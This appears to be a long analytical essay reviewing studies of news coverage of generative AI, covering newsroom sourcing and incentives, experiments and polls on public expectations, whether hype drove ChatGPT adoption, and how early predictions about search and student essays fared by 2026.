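*Ship Cadence Is the New Marketing*, an article in the public relations trade publication Everything PR News, argues that AI companies have replaced the annual launch season with a continuous stream of models, price changes and safety updates, which has become "its own communications channel". Public relations people have a professional interest in believing that publicity is planned. But the stream gives editors a new reason to write about the companies every few days, whether or not the companies intend it to.

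Editors have to cover a product announcement within a day or two, before it becomes old news, but when they are busy they can always put off a story about whether a hospital still uses the product a year later. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, complains that follow-up reporting on whether a product worked, whether people adopted it, and what its drawbacks were is missing. By the time reporters could answer those questions, they have moved on to the next launch. Porto blames the economics of news more than the reporters, since newsrooms with little money can't spare people for slow work.

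Reporters also follow one another. Charlie Warzel, who covers technology for The Atlantic, told Straight Arrow that social media has a "swarming effect" on journalists, who feel that the whole world is discussing a subject because their own feeds are. Fermiano and Goerg's *From Hype to Reality*, a report for the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that supports journalism, surveyed 90 journalists in 32 countries about where they got their information about AI. News sites were the most common source, at 63%, ahead of academic journals (49%) and the technology industry's public relations (31%). Other outlets can therefore repeat one outlet's mistake as fact, as happened with the estimate of 100 million ChatGPT users.

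The evidence on headline incentives is weaker. One of the 12 experts whom Fermiano and Goerg interviewed said that articles about the latest gadget get "huge responses online". Their report also compares how many English-language stories matched different search terms between August 2022 and July 2024. There were 17% fewer stories matching "AI" and "technology" than stories matching "Gaza", and 95% fewer matching "AI" and "bias". The gap is weak evidence of a preference for gadgets over problems, because the word "technology" appears in almost any article about AI, including critical ones.

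Newsrooms seeking both speed and attention produce what Valderrama Barragán and colleagues call "generative journalism". Chilean newspapers asked ChatGPT to name the country's best footballers, or had an image generator show what Chilean cities would look like in 2100, and printed the results. Some headlines called the pictures "really shocking" or "devastating". Reporters can produce these articles in minutes without interviewing anybody, and readers learn to see the software as an oracle.

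### Who gets quoted

Companies were already prominent in AI news before ChatGPT. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, analysed eight months of coverage in six British news outlets. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives. A third were based on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice as many as relied on academic sources and six times as many as relied on government sources. Elon Musk was mentioned in 12% of the articles.

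Later studies from other countries, often cited as confirmation, count different things. Valderrama Barragán and colleagues studied 6,784 articles published between 2008 and 2023 in four Chilean newspapers. They used software to group the articles by the words they share, then named the groups. They classed 1,759 articles (26%) as mainly about industry, 1,535 (23%) as mainly about technologies such as robots, new devices and generative AI, and only 749 (11%) as mainly about the state and politics. However, 30% of the articles came from Diario Financiero, a business daily, so the sample was bound to contain a lot about companies.

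The Chilean team also counted mentions of 145 people and organisations. Foreign companies, mostly American, dominated, while the Chileans mentioned were a more varied group that included academics and civil society. Because the team counted mentions rather than quotations, an article attacking Google would add to Google's total. To measure criticism, the team searched for eight groups of terms. Ethics and privacy came up often, but racial discrimination and insecure work hardly ever did. Frequent use of a term didn't always mean criticism of AI, since most articles that mentioned climate change presented AI as a way to fight it and left out the energy AI uses. Critical terms became more common over the years.

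Part of the coverage in Africa comes from abroad. *AI hype through an African lens*, by Sisanda Nkoala and three colleagues, examined 724 online articles from 26 countries, published between June 2022 and December 2023. Technology sections carried 36% of them and business sections 19%. The French news agency AFP supplied 15%, and Research Snipers, a site about gadgets and technology companies, supplied 13%. Press releases made up 9%. Companies or organisations wrote these themselves, so no reporter had the chance to question the claims.

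In Nkoala and colleagues' sample, African journalists and content creators wrote 29% of the articles and African news organisations 4%, against 21% for Western news organisations and 5% for Western journalists. These figures don't quite support the abstract's conclusion that "Western authors dominate coverage". The sample also included only about 4% of the South African and Nigerian articles the team found, but all of those from most of the smaller countries. If small newsrooms use more agency material, the sample overstates the foreign share of what Africans read. Foreign copy is not necessarily hyped, either. One AFP story that ran in Ghana had the headline "Musk's AI letter is a 'hot mess' of hype, say critics".

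The most detailed count of quotations comes from Germany. In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues examined 905 articles about text-generating AI that ten German newspapers and magazines published between November 2022 and April 2024. They recorded 1,247 instances of someone being quoted on the subject. Companies supplied 30% of these speakers, the same share as science, so business people did not do most of the talking. Politicians and officials made up 12%.

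The balance changes when the researchers sort the speakers by expertise. About 730 qualified as experts of some kind. Of these, 41% had practical expertise in building AI, and most of that group worked for AI or software companies. Another 25% offered moral judgements about AI's consequences, and only 20% had scientific knowledge of how the technology works. This means that many of the scientists in the newspapers were there to discuss ethics or social effects.

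A reporter might quote a Google manager on what a new model can do and a philosopher on whether it should do it. The article looks balanced because it quotes both business and academia, but no independent source has said whether the model does what the manager claims. The philosopher may even accept the claim and warn about its consequences, so a careful newspaper can end up publishing a warning based on an unverified claim.

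Lüders and colleagues probably overstate how much practical expertise the public heard. Under their coding rules, anyone who worked for a company that develops AI could count as an expert in development because of their employer. They give Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as an example. They also warn that the coders did not agree well enough on these categories to support firm conclusions. But even if some of the "practical experts" were only executives, independent technical knowledge was still just as scarce.

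In *Framing Generative AI*, Lee and Park (2026) found that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal went beyond product news, writing most often about the effects of generative AI on society and the economy. They also found that the newspapers placed responsibility for ethical problems with society more often than with individuals. The choice of sources still seems to matter in the American press, since Vicsek and colleagues found a more positive tone when only developers or vendors discussed their own AI tools.

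### Why independent checks are rare

Few reporters specialise in AI. News organisations had been cutting specialist reporting, including on science and technology, according to Brennen, the British study's lead researcher, in the Reuters Institute's announcement. Half of the 90 journalists in the Pulitzer Center's survey had never written a story about AI, even though people who answer a voluntary survey on AI coverage are probably more interested in it than most. The experts in the same report say reporters often don't know which questions to ask.

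Even a reporter who understood language models perfectly would lack information they need, such as what data a company trained its model on, because companies treat much of it as a trade secret. Qualified experts without ties to the industry are also hard to find. Several of the Pulitzer Center's experts believed that big technology companies sponsor many of the specialists the press consults.

Some reporters leave technical disagreement out of their stories. For *Navigating the AI Hype*, Kuai (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese journalists, only two of whom mainly covered technology. One interviewee, from a national broadcaster's online service, described forums where some experts called AI harmless and others demanded immediate safety rules. Because the journalist could not tell who was right, the newsroom sometimes left out some of these views to avoid spreading misinformation. Readers of those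 stories would not learn that the experts disagreed.

Companies can also pressure reporters directly. A journalist at a private Chinese technology outlet told Kuai that after a negative story, the company's public relations staff would call immediately and try to have it withdrawn. Some outlets had investment from the companies they covered, so this journalist would ask a supervisor before pursuing inside information about a large company. Most of the testimony that Kuai quotes about such pressure comes from this one person, so it would be risky to assume that newsrooms elsewhere work the same way.

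### News organisations with their own plans for AI

News organisations also use AI, and some sell their archives to the companies that build it. *AI Hype and its Function*, by Schaetz and Schjøtt, is the best account of how hype works inside a news organisation. The researchers spent eight months observing the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, as it tried to develop AI tools for five local newsrooms.

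The Journalist's Resource's *AI in the newsroom* reports that the project began in 2021 with a grant from the Knight Foundation. Promises that AI would transform journalism helped secure the money. The AP's online seminars about AI drew fewer than 100 people each. After ChatGPT appeared, attendance rose to more than 1,500, although the local tools were still unproven.

The tools were modest. One wrote weather alerts for a newspaper in Puerto Rico. Another turned police logs into short news items for the Brainerd Dispatch in Minnesota, but the logs came in so many formats that the developers limited the tool to three police agencies. People still had to check the output, which took some of the time the tools were supposed to save. Aimee Rinehart, one of the project's managers, said reporters had gained some time, but called the general promise of more time for journalism "marketing terminology"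 that "hasn't really been proven".

Schaetz explains in Cho's *Q&A with Nadja Schaetz* that in a tiny newsroom, someone has to stop doing other work to run an experiment, and an editor will agree only if the result sounds promising. The managers at the news agency therefore raised expectations to get the project started and lowered them once it was under way, which is a small-scale example of the promise-requirement cycle.

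Lewis and colleagues put such cases into a wider scheme. They distinguish five functions that hype about technology can have for journalism:

| Function | What hype does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attentional | Persuades people in the newsroom that a technology deserves attention, and gives status to those who seem to understand it | A reporter becomes the office authority on AI |
| Orientational | Directs money and staff within the organisation | AP employees found it easier to justify a project by calling it an "AI project" |
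| Signalling | Tells the public that the technology matters, and that the news organisation is modern | A newspaper advertises its own use of AI |
| Mobilising | Brings about deals with outsiders, or resistance to them | The Wall Street Journal and Axios work with OpenAI, while unions bargain for limits |
| Reflexive | Makes journalists reconsider what their job is | Reporters ask which parts of their work a machine should do |

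The scheme sorts observations but doesn't test them. It is mainly useful for showing that a newsroom can have practical reasons to sustain excitement about AI even if its reporters are sceptical. Only the signalling function is directly about what readers see.

It is uncertain whether these interests affect the news. The AP study was about AI tools and does not show that the agency's reporters wrote more favourably about AI because their employer was building them.

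Managers and reporters may also want different things. Tani (2026) reported in *It's bots vs. reporters at the AP* that one of the AP's AI leaders told staff that resistance was "futile" during an argument about The Plain Dealer in Cleveland. An applicant for a reporting fellowship there had withdrawn after learning that an AI tool would write the stories from the fellow's notes. A reporter whose boss says AI is inevitable might repeat the claim in print or become more suspicious of similar claims.

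### What journalists say in their defence

The journalists Kuai interviewed mostly rejected the charge of hype. They said they covered AI when something happened, such as a summit, a product launch, a new regulation or a fraud case, and did not invent topics to keep the subject alive. One said of the attention to AI, "Even if I don't hype it up, it will still happen."

Much of this defence is sound. A new model that millions of people will use is news, and a newspaper that ignored it would fail its readers. The company that built the model knows most about it, so a reporter who didn't call it would be negligent. And as Warzel points out, when the heads of AI companies say their products will put most people out of work, asking them about it is part of a reporter's job.

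The newsworthiness of launches is a better defence of the number of stories about them than of how those stories are worded. A launch can be newsworthy even if the company's description of it is untrue. A reporter can cover it on the day and still attribute claims to the company, explain who ran the tests, and leave out promotional adjectives.

People are also poor judges of whether their own work is balanced. Chen and colleagues, whose work Lewis and colleagues review, found that Chinese coverage of ChatGPT was often sensational and relied repeatedly on technology companies and their executives. They mainly blame commercial outlets, whereas most of Kuai's interviewees worked for national, provincial or city media, so both studies could be right about different parts of the press. Kuai's interviewees also had a political reason to sound positive, since China's government treats AI as a national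 priority. One said that the news media "selectively tells the truth" and focuses on the benefits.

### Remedies and how well they work

The most common advice, which *AI Hype in Journalism* also gives, is to use a wider range of expert sources. More specifically, the German figures suggest that for every claim about what a system can do, reporters should consult someone outside the company who knows how such systems work. A critic chosen only for being critical is less useful. One of the Pulitzer Center's experts complained about reporters who call and, in effect, ask for a quick explanation of why something is bad.

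The best evidence for this advice is the link Vicsek and colleagues found between sources and tone, but it is only a correlation. A more negative article also isn't necessarily more accurate. If a product works, adding an independent expert might make the story better informed and just as favourable.

Reporters could also check benchmark claims, the results that companies announce on standard tests. They can rarely do a full check by the deadline. Martínez's recalculation of GPT-4's bar exam ranking appeared in a journal a year after the headlines. But they could phone to ask who ran the test, whom the model was compared with, and whether anyone else can repeat it. The second question might have been enough in GPT-4's case, because the comparison group included many people who had already failed the exam.

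Newsrooms can test some products themselves. The BBC examined how well chatbots summarised its journalism, found errors, and publicly pressed the companies to reconsider, according to Lewis and colleagues. A broadcaster is well qualified to judge summaries of its own stories, but would find it much harder to test whether a model can break into a bank's computers.

Training would help reporters ask better questions, and the experts in Fermiano and Goerg's report view it favourably. However, the Pulitzer Center runs such a programme, and the report does not compare journalists' stories from before and after they took part. *How Media Unions Stabilize Technological Hype* (Ananny and Karr, 2025) examines a different remedy, union contracts that limit the use of AI. These contracts may protect reporters from being replaced by chatbots, but they don't stop reporters from exaggerating what chatbots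 can do.

None of these studies tested whether a remedy reduced exaggerated claims in print. The advice is still worth following where it takes little effort, and news agencies are a sensible place to start. AFP alone supplied about one in seven of the African articles, so an editor there who changes "can" to "the company says it can" corrects the story in many newspapers at once, including those with nobody to check it.

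## What the coverage did to public expectations

A newspaper can exaggerate every day without changing what anybody expects. Whether coverage of generative AI influenced the public is a question about readers, and it covers at least four possible effects. Suppose a tenant comes across a story about Quill, the imaginary chatbot that writes letters to landlords:

- **Attention:** She learns that Quill exists.
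- **Beliefs:** She comes to think that Quill will soon handle her whole case.
- **Feelings:** She is excited about Quill, or afraid of it.
- **Use:** She signs up and has it write a letter.

One effect can occur without the others. A frightening story might make her curious enough to try Quill, and a dull letter might then lower her expectations. The argument that the press misled the public depends on what people believed, while Pedersen's claim about students is about use.

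Nobody can detect any of these effects by analysing articles, because an article contains the same words whether its readers believed it, laughed at it or never opened it. Researchers have three main ways to study the readers:

| Method | What researchers do | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Randomly assign people to different articles, then ask everyone the same questions | That an article caused a difference | People read because they are taking part in a study, and usually answer within minutes |
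| Panel survey | Question the same people at least twice | Whether people who follow the news more change their views differently | These people also differ from others in ways the survey may miss |
| Timing study | Compare the dates of coverage with the dates of sign-ups | That coverage came too late to explain an effect | A launch can cause both the coverage and the sign-ups |

### Experiments that measured expectations

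In May 2024, researchers randomly assigned American adults to one of three groups. One group read a mock news article called "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", another read an article of similar length about the risks, and a control group read only a short definition of AI. Both articles covered the same subjects. On education, for example, the first said AI would tailor lessons to each student, and the second said students might no longer learn to write. The 3,036 people in the final sample then rated how future advances in AI would affect jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life, from 1 (definitely negative) to 7 (definitely positive).

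Compared with the control group, the favourable article raised the average rating by 0.40 points and the unfavourable one lowered it by 0.80. The unfavourable article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the favourable one had no significant effect on it.

These are substantial changes for an article of about 400 words, but each article gave many arguments for one side. In an earlier American experiment, a single sentence had much less effect. Support for developing AI was 59% among people who read a sentence about its promise, 55% among those who read one about its dangers, and 58% among those who read neither. The 2024 survey also ended the session of anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so this rule probably left more patient readers in the other two groups than in the control group.

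The seven-point rating measures whether people expect good or harm from AI, not how much they think it can do. Someone who expects AI to take over every office job and someone who expects it to bungle medical diagnoses might both answer 2, though only the first believes AI is very capable. Hoes and Gilardi came closer to measuring what critics of the press need to show when they found that headlines about human extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe.

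The timing a story gives for AI's effects can also shape what readers expect. In the online experiment in Choi's *Temporal Framing in Balanced News Coverage of Artificial Intelligence and Public Attitudes*, people read about both the advantages and disadvantages of AI. They perceived greater risks, but not greater benefits, when the article placed the effects in the near rather than the distant future. If this holds for real news, even balanced stories may have alarmed readers when they presented AI's effects as imminent.

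Other experiments suggest that it is easier to change people's attitudes to AI than their forecasts. For Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024), in *Artists or art thieves?*, 1,035 Americans took a survey between 8 and 18 December 2022, just after ChatGPT's launch. It was about image generators, which produce pictures from written descriptions. Four groups each saw a real tweet, and a control group saw none. The researchers then measured support for AI art and agreement that the software would take artists' jobs and steal their styles, both on scales from 0 to 4. The table shows the difference from the control group, with an asterisk for statistically significant results:

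| Tweet | Support for AI art | Belief in lost jobs and stolen styles |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company's founder says AI art is real art | +0.23* | −0.14 |
| An artist is "extremely concerned" | −0.28* | +0.18 |
| CNN reports that artists are furious | −0.16 | +0.01 |
| The New York Times reports both sides of a dispute over an art prize | −0.08 | +0.01 |

None of the tweets significantly changed how strongly people agreed that image generators would take artists' jobs, compared with seeing no tweet, although people who saw the worried artist's tweet scored 0.32 points higher than those who saw the founder's. About half of all respondents already agreed with this forecast, so many people had formed the expectation before the heaviest coverage of generative AI began. The two tweets from news organisations had the weakest effects, but full articles are much longer and may affect readers differently,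 and the tweets differed in their pictures as well as their words.

### Experiments on trust and credibility

Several experiments that might be cited as evidence about hype did not measure what participants expected AI to do. *The hype effect*, which varied hype most directly, showed 622 participants in the United States one of ten video segments about AI in self-driving cars or finance. The segments varied in how strongly they exaggerated, whether the outcome was good or bad, and who the source was. Neither the strength of the hype nor the kind of outcome had much direct effect on how credible viewers found the scientists.

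Viewers who felt more anxious gave lower credibility ratings to scientists, journalists and news sources. The researchers measured anxiety but did not assign it, so the hype may not have caused the distrust. People who distrust the news may just be more anxious about AI. With only about 62 viewers per version, the experiment could also have missed small effects. Most importantly, people can come away with an inflated idea of self-driving cars without finding a scientist any more credible.

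Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues (2025), in *A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation*, expected alarming news about generative AI to help journalism. They thought readers who learned that AI could produce realistic fakes would become unsure what was true and turn to journalists, who check facts. They preregistered their predictions and methods before running the experiment. In June 2023, 658 Dutch participants read either an article about elderly workers or one of five versions of an article about generative AI and disinformation. One version was neutral, and the others were alarmist, reassuring, focused on what people might gain, or focused on what they might lose.

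To measure uncertainty, the researchers showed participants four captioned news pictures, two AI-generated, and asked whether each was real and how sure they were. None of the articles made people significantly less sure. But trust in journalism fell by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale among readers of the alarmist version and by 0.35 among readers of the version about losses.

The finding that trust fell needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The researchers compared five versions of the article with the control on six outcomes. At the usual threshold, one or two of those 30 comparisons would look significant by chance. However, both significant results concerned the same outcome and came from the two versions written to worry people. If the effect is real, alarmist coverage may weaken its own influence, since readers who trust journalists less may also discount what they write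 about AI.

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two experiments run in Germany in August 2025. All 862 participants in one experiment read that an AI chatbot had given patients better answers than doctors had, but some articles presented this as progress and others as a risk. The progress version raised trust in AI by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale when the article did not describe the chatbot's character. The effect almost disappeared when the article also called the chatbot precise and objective, or warm and empathetic. Averaged across these three conditions, it was about 0.14 points.

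In the other experiment, 868 people read either an optimistic or a worrying article about AI and labour shortages, then used a chatbot to learn about brain–computer interfaces. Which article they read had no significant direct effect on how much they trusted the chatbot, how useful they found it or whether they meant to use such a system. There was a small indirect effect on trust, because the optimistic article reduced fear and less fearful people trusted the chatbot slightly more.

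Using a chatbot for a few minutes may affect people's expectations more than reading about AI in a newspaper. The two experiments can't establish this, because they also used different articles, and the second article was not about the chatbot that people tried. To test it, researchers would have to give everyone the same article and let only half of them use the product it describes.

### People who follow the news

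Experiments measure the effect of one article, but real readers see hundreds and choose which to read. Surveys can capture these long-term habits, but cause and effect are harder to tell apart in survey data.

Choi, Lee and colleagues surveyed 1,206 US adults for *How the Public Makes Sense of Artificial Intelligence* and found that people who encountered more information about AI in the media supported it more. The link was strongest among people who felt more anger and less hope about AI. The media coverage may have increased support, or people who already supported AI may have sought out more news about it.

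In the image-generator survey, people who followed technology news very closely scored 0.69 points higher on support for AI art than those who did not follow it at all, and 0.42 points higher on the belief that the software would take artists' jobs and styles. This may be because news about AI leads readers to expect large effects, both good and bad, as critics of hype suspect. It may also be because people who already think a technology is important have more reason to read about it.

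A panel survey by Brewer and colleagues deals with part of this problem. They questioned 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn, so they could compare people who had started with the same opinion of AI. Those who followed technology news nearly every day ended up about 0.3 points more favourable, on a five-point scale, than those who rarely followed it. The researchers also found that news stories about AI in this period more often presented it as social progress (55%) than as a Pandora's box (33%), so readers' opinions moved in the direction of the coverage.

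However, the link depended on how often people watched science fiction. Among those who seldom or never did, following technology news made almost no difference to later support for AI. Among regular viewers, predicted support rose from 2.40 for those who rarely followed technology news to 2.89 for those who followed it most. Favourable news may have helped these viewers form an opinion of the machines they saw in films. The panel ended two years before ChatGPT's release, and it measured support for AI, not beliefs about what AI would be able to do.

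### Interviews with Hungarian journalists and copywriters

The most direct evidence that coverage of ChatGPT changed expectations comes from interviews in Budapest. For *Shifting job expectations in the era of generative AI hype*, Vicsek, Pinter and Bauer (2024) spoke to 15 journalists and 15 copywriters in April and May 2023. Most had given AI little thought before and assumed automation threatened factory jobs. News about ChatGPT prompted interviewees to try it and reconsider their own futures.

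These people recalled that the news had raised their expectations of AI, and that using ChatGPT had then partly lowered them. One journalist said, "after I tried it, I wasn't as scared as I was before". But many still expected AI to take over routine writing, such as short news items, and they did not go back to believing that it was a problem only for factory workers.

Vicsek, Pinter and Bauer report that their interviewees were also sceptical of the coverage, calling it superficial and driven by clickbait. Some journalists were harshest about the Hungarian media they worked in. The interviewees compared AI with social media or smartphones, which had changed their work without ending it, rather than with the Industrial Revolution.

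Their confidence had other sources too. They thought AI endangered junior staff, but nobody described themselves as junior, even those with less than four years' experience. The researchers suspect optimism bias, the tendency to think that bad things are more likely to happen to others. Similarly, in a Hungarian survey from September 2023, 58% of adults agreed that AI would replace many people's work, but only 8% of workers feared for their own jobs. Readers can therefore believe a newspaper's claim that AI will change the economy and still not expect it to change their own lives.

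Thirty interviews are too few to show how common this pattern was. Journalists and copywriters have a professional reason to try a program that writes, and they know how dramatic headlines get written. The interviewees were also recalling what they had expected several months earlier. Still, the interviews suggest that hype can raise expectations without keeping them high, at least among people who can easily test the product. Readers cannot easily test other claims, such as the claim that AI will soon design medicines.

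### What the public expects now

In a Pew Research Center survey in December 2022, around the time of ChatGPT's launch, only 20% of Americans called software that makes pictures from keywords a major advance for the visual arts. Another 26% called it a minor advance.

Pollsters have found that people expect large effects from AI but are not enthusiastic about them. In a YouGov poll of March 2024, 57% of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country, and 10% thought AI would increase it. Pew's 2025 report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports that 64% of Americans expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Only 17% thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over that period.

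People were still uneasy about AI in the autumn of 2026. In October, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, published a survey titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Even so, 21% of US adults in the survey said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or issue in the November elections.

Distrust extends to the people who build AI. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* uses a national panel from 2023 to 2025 to compare Americans' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents rated AI scientists lowest, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences.

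The public nevertheless expects less of AI than some of the people who make it. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap*, also from October 2026, compares the company's staff with US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Anthropic's employees know more about the technology than most people and have a stake in its success, so it is unclear from the gap alone which group is closer to the truth.

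These polls do not support the idea that news coverage simply made the public optimistic about AI. If coverage shaped opinion, it may have persuaded people that AI would be powerful without persuading them that it would be good for them. But by 2026, many respondents had used chatbots themselves, encountered them at work or heard about them from friends. Opinion polls alone cannot separate those influences from the effect of the news.

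### Whether hype led students to ChatGPT

Pedersen writes that the discourse around ChatGPT "helped lead to" student adoption, which allows for other causes. Elsewhere she makes a stronger claim, calling AI hype a rhetorical strategy that "got people to adopt generative AI". The timing seriously weakens this stronger claim, because ChatGPT's first million users signed up within five days of its release, before most of the coverage appeared.

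Students also seem to have adopted ChatGPT quickly. Pedersen cites a poll in which 30% of college students had used it for schoolwork in 2022, which can only mean December. If the respondents were American, that would be more than five million students in a month, though the poll appeared in 2023, so some of them may have started in January. At least six of the ten articles Pedersen uses to illustrate her four themes date from April or May, too late to have persuaded anyone to open an account over the winter.

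Her claim is more plausible for people who joined later. ChatGPT gained tens of millions of users by about the end of January, while coverage was increasing. News could have brought in many of them, but growing use also gave journalists a reason to write about it. Published user totals are too rough to separate these effects. Pedersen, for instance, reports 100 million "active users" a year after the launch, the same number UBS estimated for January, but does not say whether she means weekly or monthly users.

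Three other explanations fit the early growth at least as well:

- **Word of mouth.** A student can show a classmate a finished essay in less time than it takes to read an article about one. Users were also soon exchanging examples on Reddit.
- **Free access.** Anyone curious could try ChatGPT in a browser at no cost. The model behind it was not new, which suggests that easy access to the technology mattered more than a sudden improvement in it.
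- **Usefulness.** ChatGPT saved students time on work they had to do anyway, as Pedersen herself acknowledges.

Teachers also heard about ChatGPT from sources other than legacy news. By May 2023, OpenAI's website listed ways to use it in education, from drafting lesson plans to designing quizzes. The open-education community #creativeHE published a collection of ideas for using AI in courses. Some of this was promotion, and it may well have influenced universities.

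Hype also explains why people try a product better than it explains why they keep using it. In the Hungarian survey, 19% of adults had tried ChatGPT by September 2023, but only 4% used it regularly. News coverage could have made many of the 19% curious enough to try it, while the regular users had presumably found it useful for something.

The weaker version of Pedersen's claim is therefore reasonable. Many people learned from the news that ChatGPT existed, and some people in the Hungarian interviews tried it for that reason. But students would have learned the same thing from a plain report that a free chatbot could write essays. There is no evidence that appeals to the machine's superiority, or threats that it would spread anyway, persuaded students to try it who would have ignored a plain report. Such threats may have influenced university managers more, who had to decide what to do about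 ChatGPT while students were already using it.

### A study that could settle the question

Researchers can no longer run the decisive experiment with ChatGPT, because almost every student has heard of it, but they could run it with a new product. Suppose the makers of Quill are about to release a version for students who rent. Before the launch, researchers randomly assign students to three groups. One group reads a hyped article claiming that Quill outperforms lawyers and will soon be unavoidable. Another reads a plain article with the same facts about what Quill does, what it costs and where to find it. The third reads about something else. With the students' permission, the company records who signs up and who is still using Quill eight weeks later.

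Suppose 12% of students sign up after reading the hyped article, 11% after the plain one and 5% after the unrelated one. News would have a large effect on use, but hype would add only one percentage point. The researchers would need about 16,000 students in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference. If 20% signed up after the hyped article, a few hundred students per group would be enough, and Pedersen's stronger claim would have good support.

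The same experiment could measure expectations properly if the researchers asked students, before and after they tried Quill, how many of its letters out of ten contain no mistakes. The true figure is nine, so the answers would show whether the hyped article made students expect too much and whether using Quill corrected their expectations.

The best remaining evidence about ChatGPT itself is probably in OpenAI's records. If the company released anonymous sign-up counts by hour and region, researchers could check whether sign-ups jumped after a local television report in the area that received it, but not in similar areas that did not. They could then compare the effects of enthusiastic reports with those of plain ones. This would be weaker than an experiment, because broadcasters do not choose their stories at random, but it would test the claim on the people it concerns.

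## Which expectations of 2022 and 2023 were too high

By December 2026, four years after ChatGPT's launch, many claims in the early coverage could be checked against what had happened, which helps show whether readers had expected too much of AI.

Claims can be scored with four verdicts:

- **Met:** The claim came true by its deadline, or by the end of 2026 if it had none.
- **Exceeded:** Events went further or faster than the writer expected.
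- **Not met:** The deadline passed and the claim had not come true.
- **Too vague to judge:** Fair judges could disagree about whether the claim came true, or it has not come true but set no deadline.

### Chatbots and search engines

The clearest failure is a forecast about search. *Gmail creator predicts A.I. bots like ChatGPT will destroy search engines* (Hearing, 2023), published in Fortune on 1 February, reported that this would happen within two years. The Gmail creator, Paul Buchheit, had tweeted the day after ChatGPT's launch that Google "may be only a year or two away from total disruption", but the headline dropped the "may". Hearing noted that search companies might adapt, but concluded that the predictions appeared to be "already starting to come true", citing Google's AI projects and Microsoft's plan to add ChatGPT to Bing.

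The two years had ended by February 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue from Google Search and related products rose 12% to $63.35 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years.

Buchheit was closer to the truth about how search would change. He expected AI to collect information through the old search engine and summarise it for the user. Google now offers such answers, and Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, describes its AI features and traditional search as becoming one product. Buchheit also wrote that Google could not fully deploy AI without destroying the most valuable part of its business. This has not happened, but there are signs of strain. Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit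 A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, points out that Google's AI Mode is growing faster than the revenue it brings in. TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026) reports how investors reacted. Alphabet's profit also fell, but Xinhua attributes that mostly to losses on investments, so the fall is weak evidence of trouble in search.

Other outlets made the same claim, some more strongly than others. Within days of the launch, The Independent ran *‘Google is done’*, a headline taken from an app developer's tweet. Grant and Metz wrote in The New York Times that chatbots were poised to "reinvent or even replace" traditional search, and "reinvent" has turned out to be a fair description. The Economist's *Is Google’s 20-year dominance of search in peril?* treated chatbots, unlike Google's earlier challengers, as an existential threat to the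 company.

The most accurate forecast came from outside the press, in LSE (2023), a January post on a London School of Economics blog. It predicted that chatbots would most likely be paired with existing search engines. It also predicted, wrongly, that most people would go back to lists of results once the novelty wore off. Google's Gemini app alone has reached a billion users. Both the blog and The Independent also printed ChatGPT's answer to a question about its chances against Google, but that answer wasn't evidence of how it would do.

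### The essay and the take-home exam

AI could already write student essays when The Atlantic published *The College Essay Is Dead* on 6 December 2022, and Marche (2022) had some evidence for saying so. A British professor had generated an essay with GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, and Marche, a former Shakespeare professor, would have given its opening paragraph a B+. A student in New Zealand had confessed to using AI to write papers.

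It is harder to say whether the essay is dead. If professors still assign essays but no longer trust them, people might disagree about whether that counts. *Why We Must Fight the Demise of the Essay* (RealClearBooks, 2025) points out that the decline began before ChatGPT. The College Board made the essay on the SAT, an American college admissions test, optional in 2016 and announced in January 2021 that it would drop it. In the summer of 2025, The New Yorker was still asking what would happen "After AI Destroys College Writing".

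Marche also gave a timetable, which is much easier to check. He thought students would take two years to figure out the technology, professors three more to recognise that students were using it, and administrators another five to decide what to do. Administrators would therefore have decided in 2032. But school districts were banning ChatGPT within weeks, and by 2024 Pedersen noted that most institutions had course policies on generative AI and academic misconduct. Marche's article, which had one of the most alarming titles of the launch period, greatly underestimated how fast teachers and administrators would react.

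Marche quoted a tweet by Kevin Bryan, a professor at the University of Toronto: "You can no longer give take-home exams/homework". Bryan thought ChatGPT already did better than the average MBA student. His claim about take-home work was probably too strong in 2022, when ChatGPT often gave plausible but wrong answers. It is reasonable in 2026 if it means that teachers can't treat unsupervised work as proof of what a student knows, though they can still set homework as practice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

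Some who wrote about essays were less certain. Herman (2022), in *Chatbot GPT and The End of High School English*, wrote only that the need for students to face a blank page "might be about to change". A contributor to Inside Higher Ed distrusted the "hyperbole" of both Atlantic articles and tested ChatGPT on a college admissions question, a simple check that any education reporter could have made.

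The coverage was right that students would use chatbots to cheat. How much cheating increased is less clear, because students who use AI for schoolwork may have permission, and those who cheat with it might otherwise have copied from a friend.

### Code, diagnosis and research

Pedersen criticises passages that describe AI in human terms, including one by Andrew Coyne in The Globe and Mail of 6 May 2023. Coyne wrote that people were on the way to building something much smarter than themselves, a machine that "does not need us" and could "even write new code for itself". Pedersen objects that chatbots show no heightened cognitive ability and simply produce efficient outputs or malfunction.

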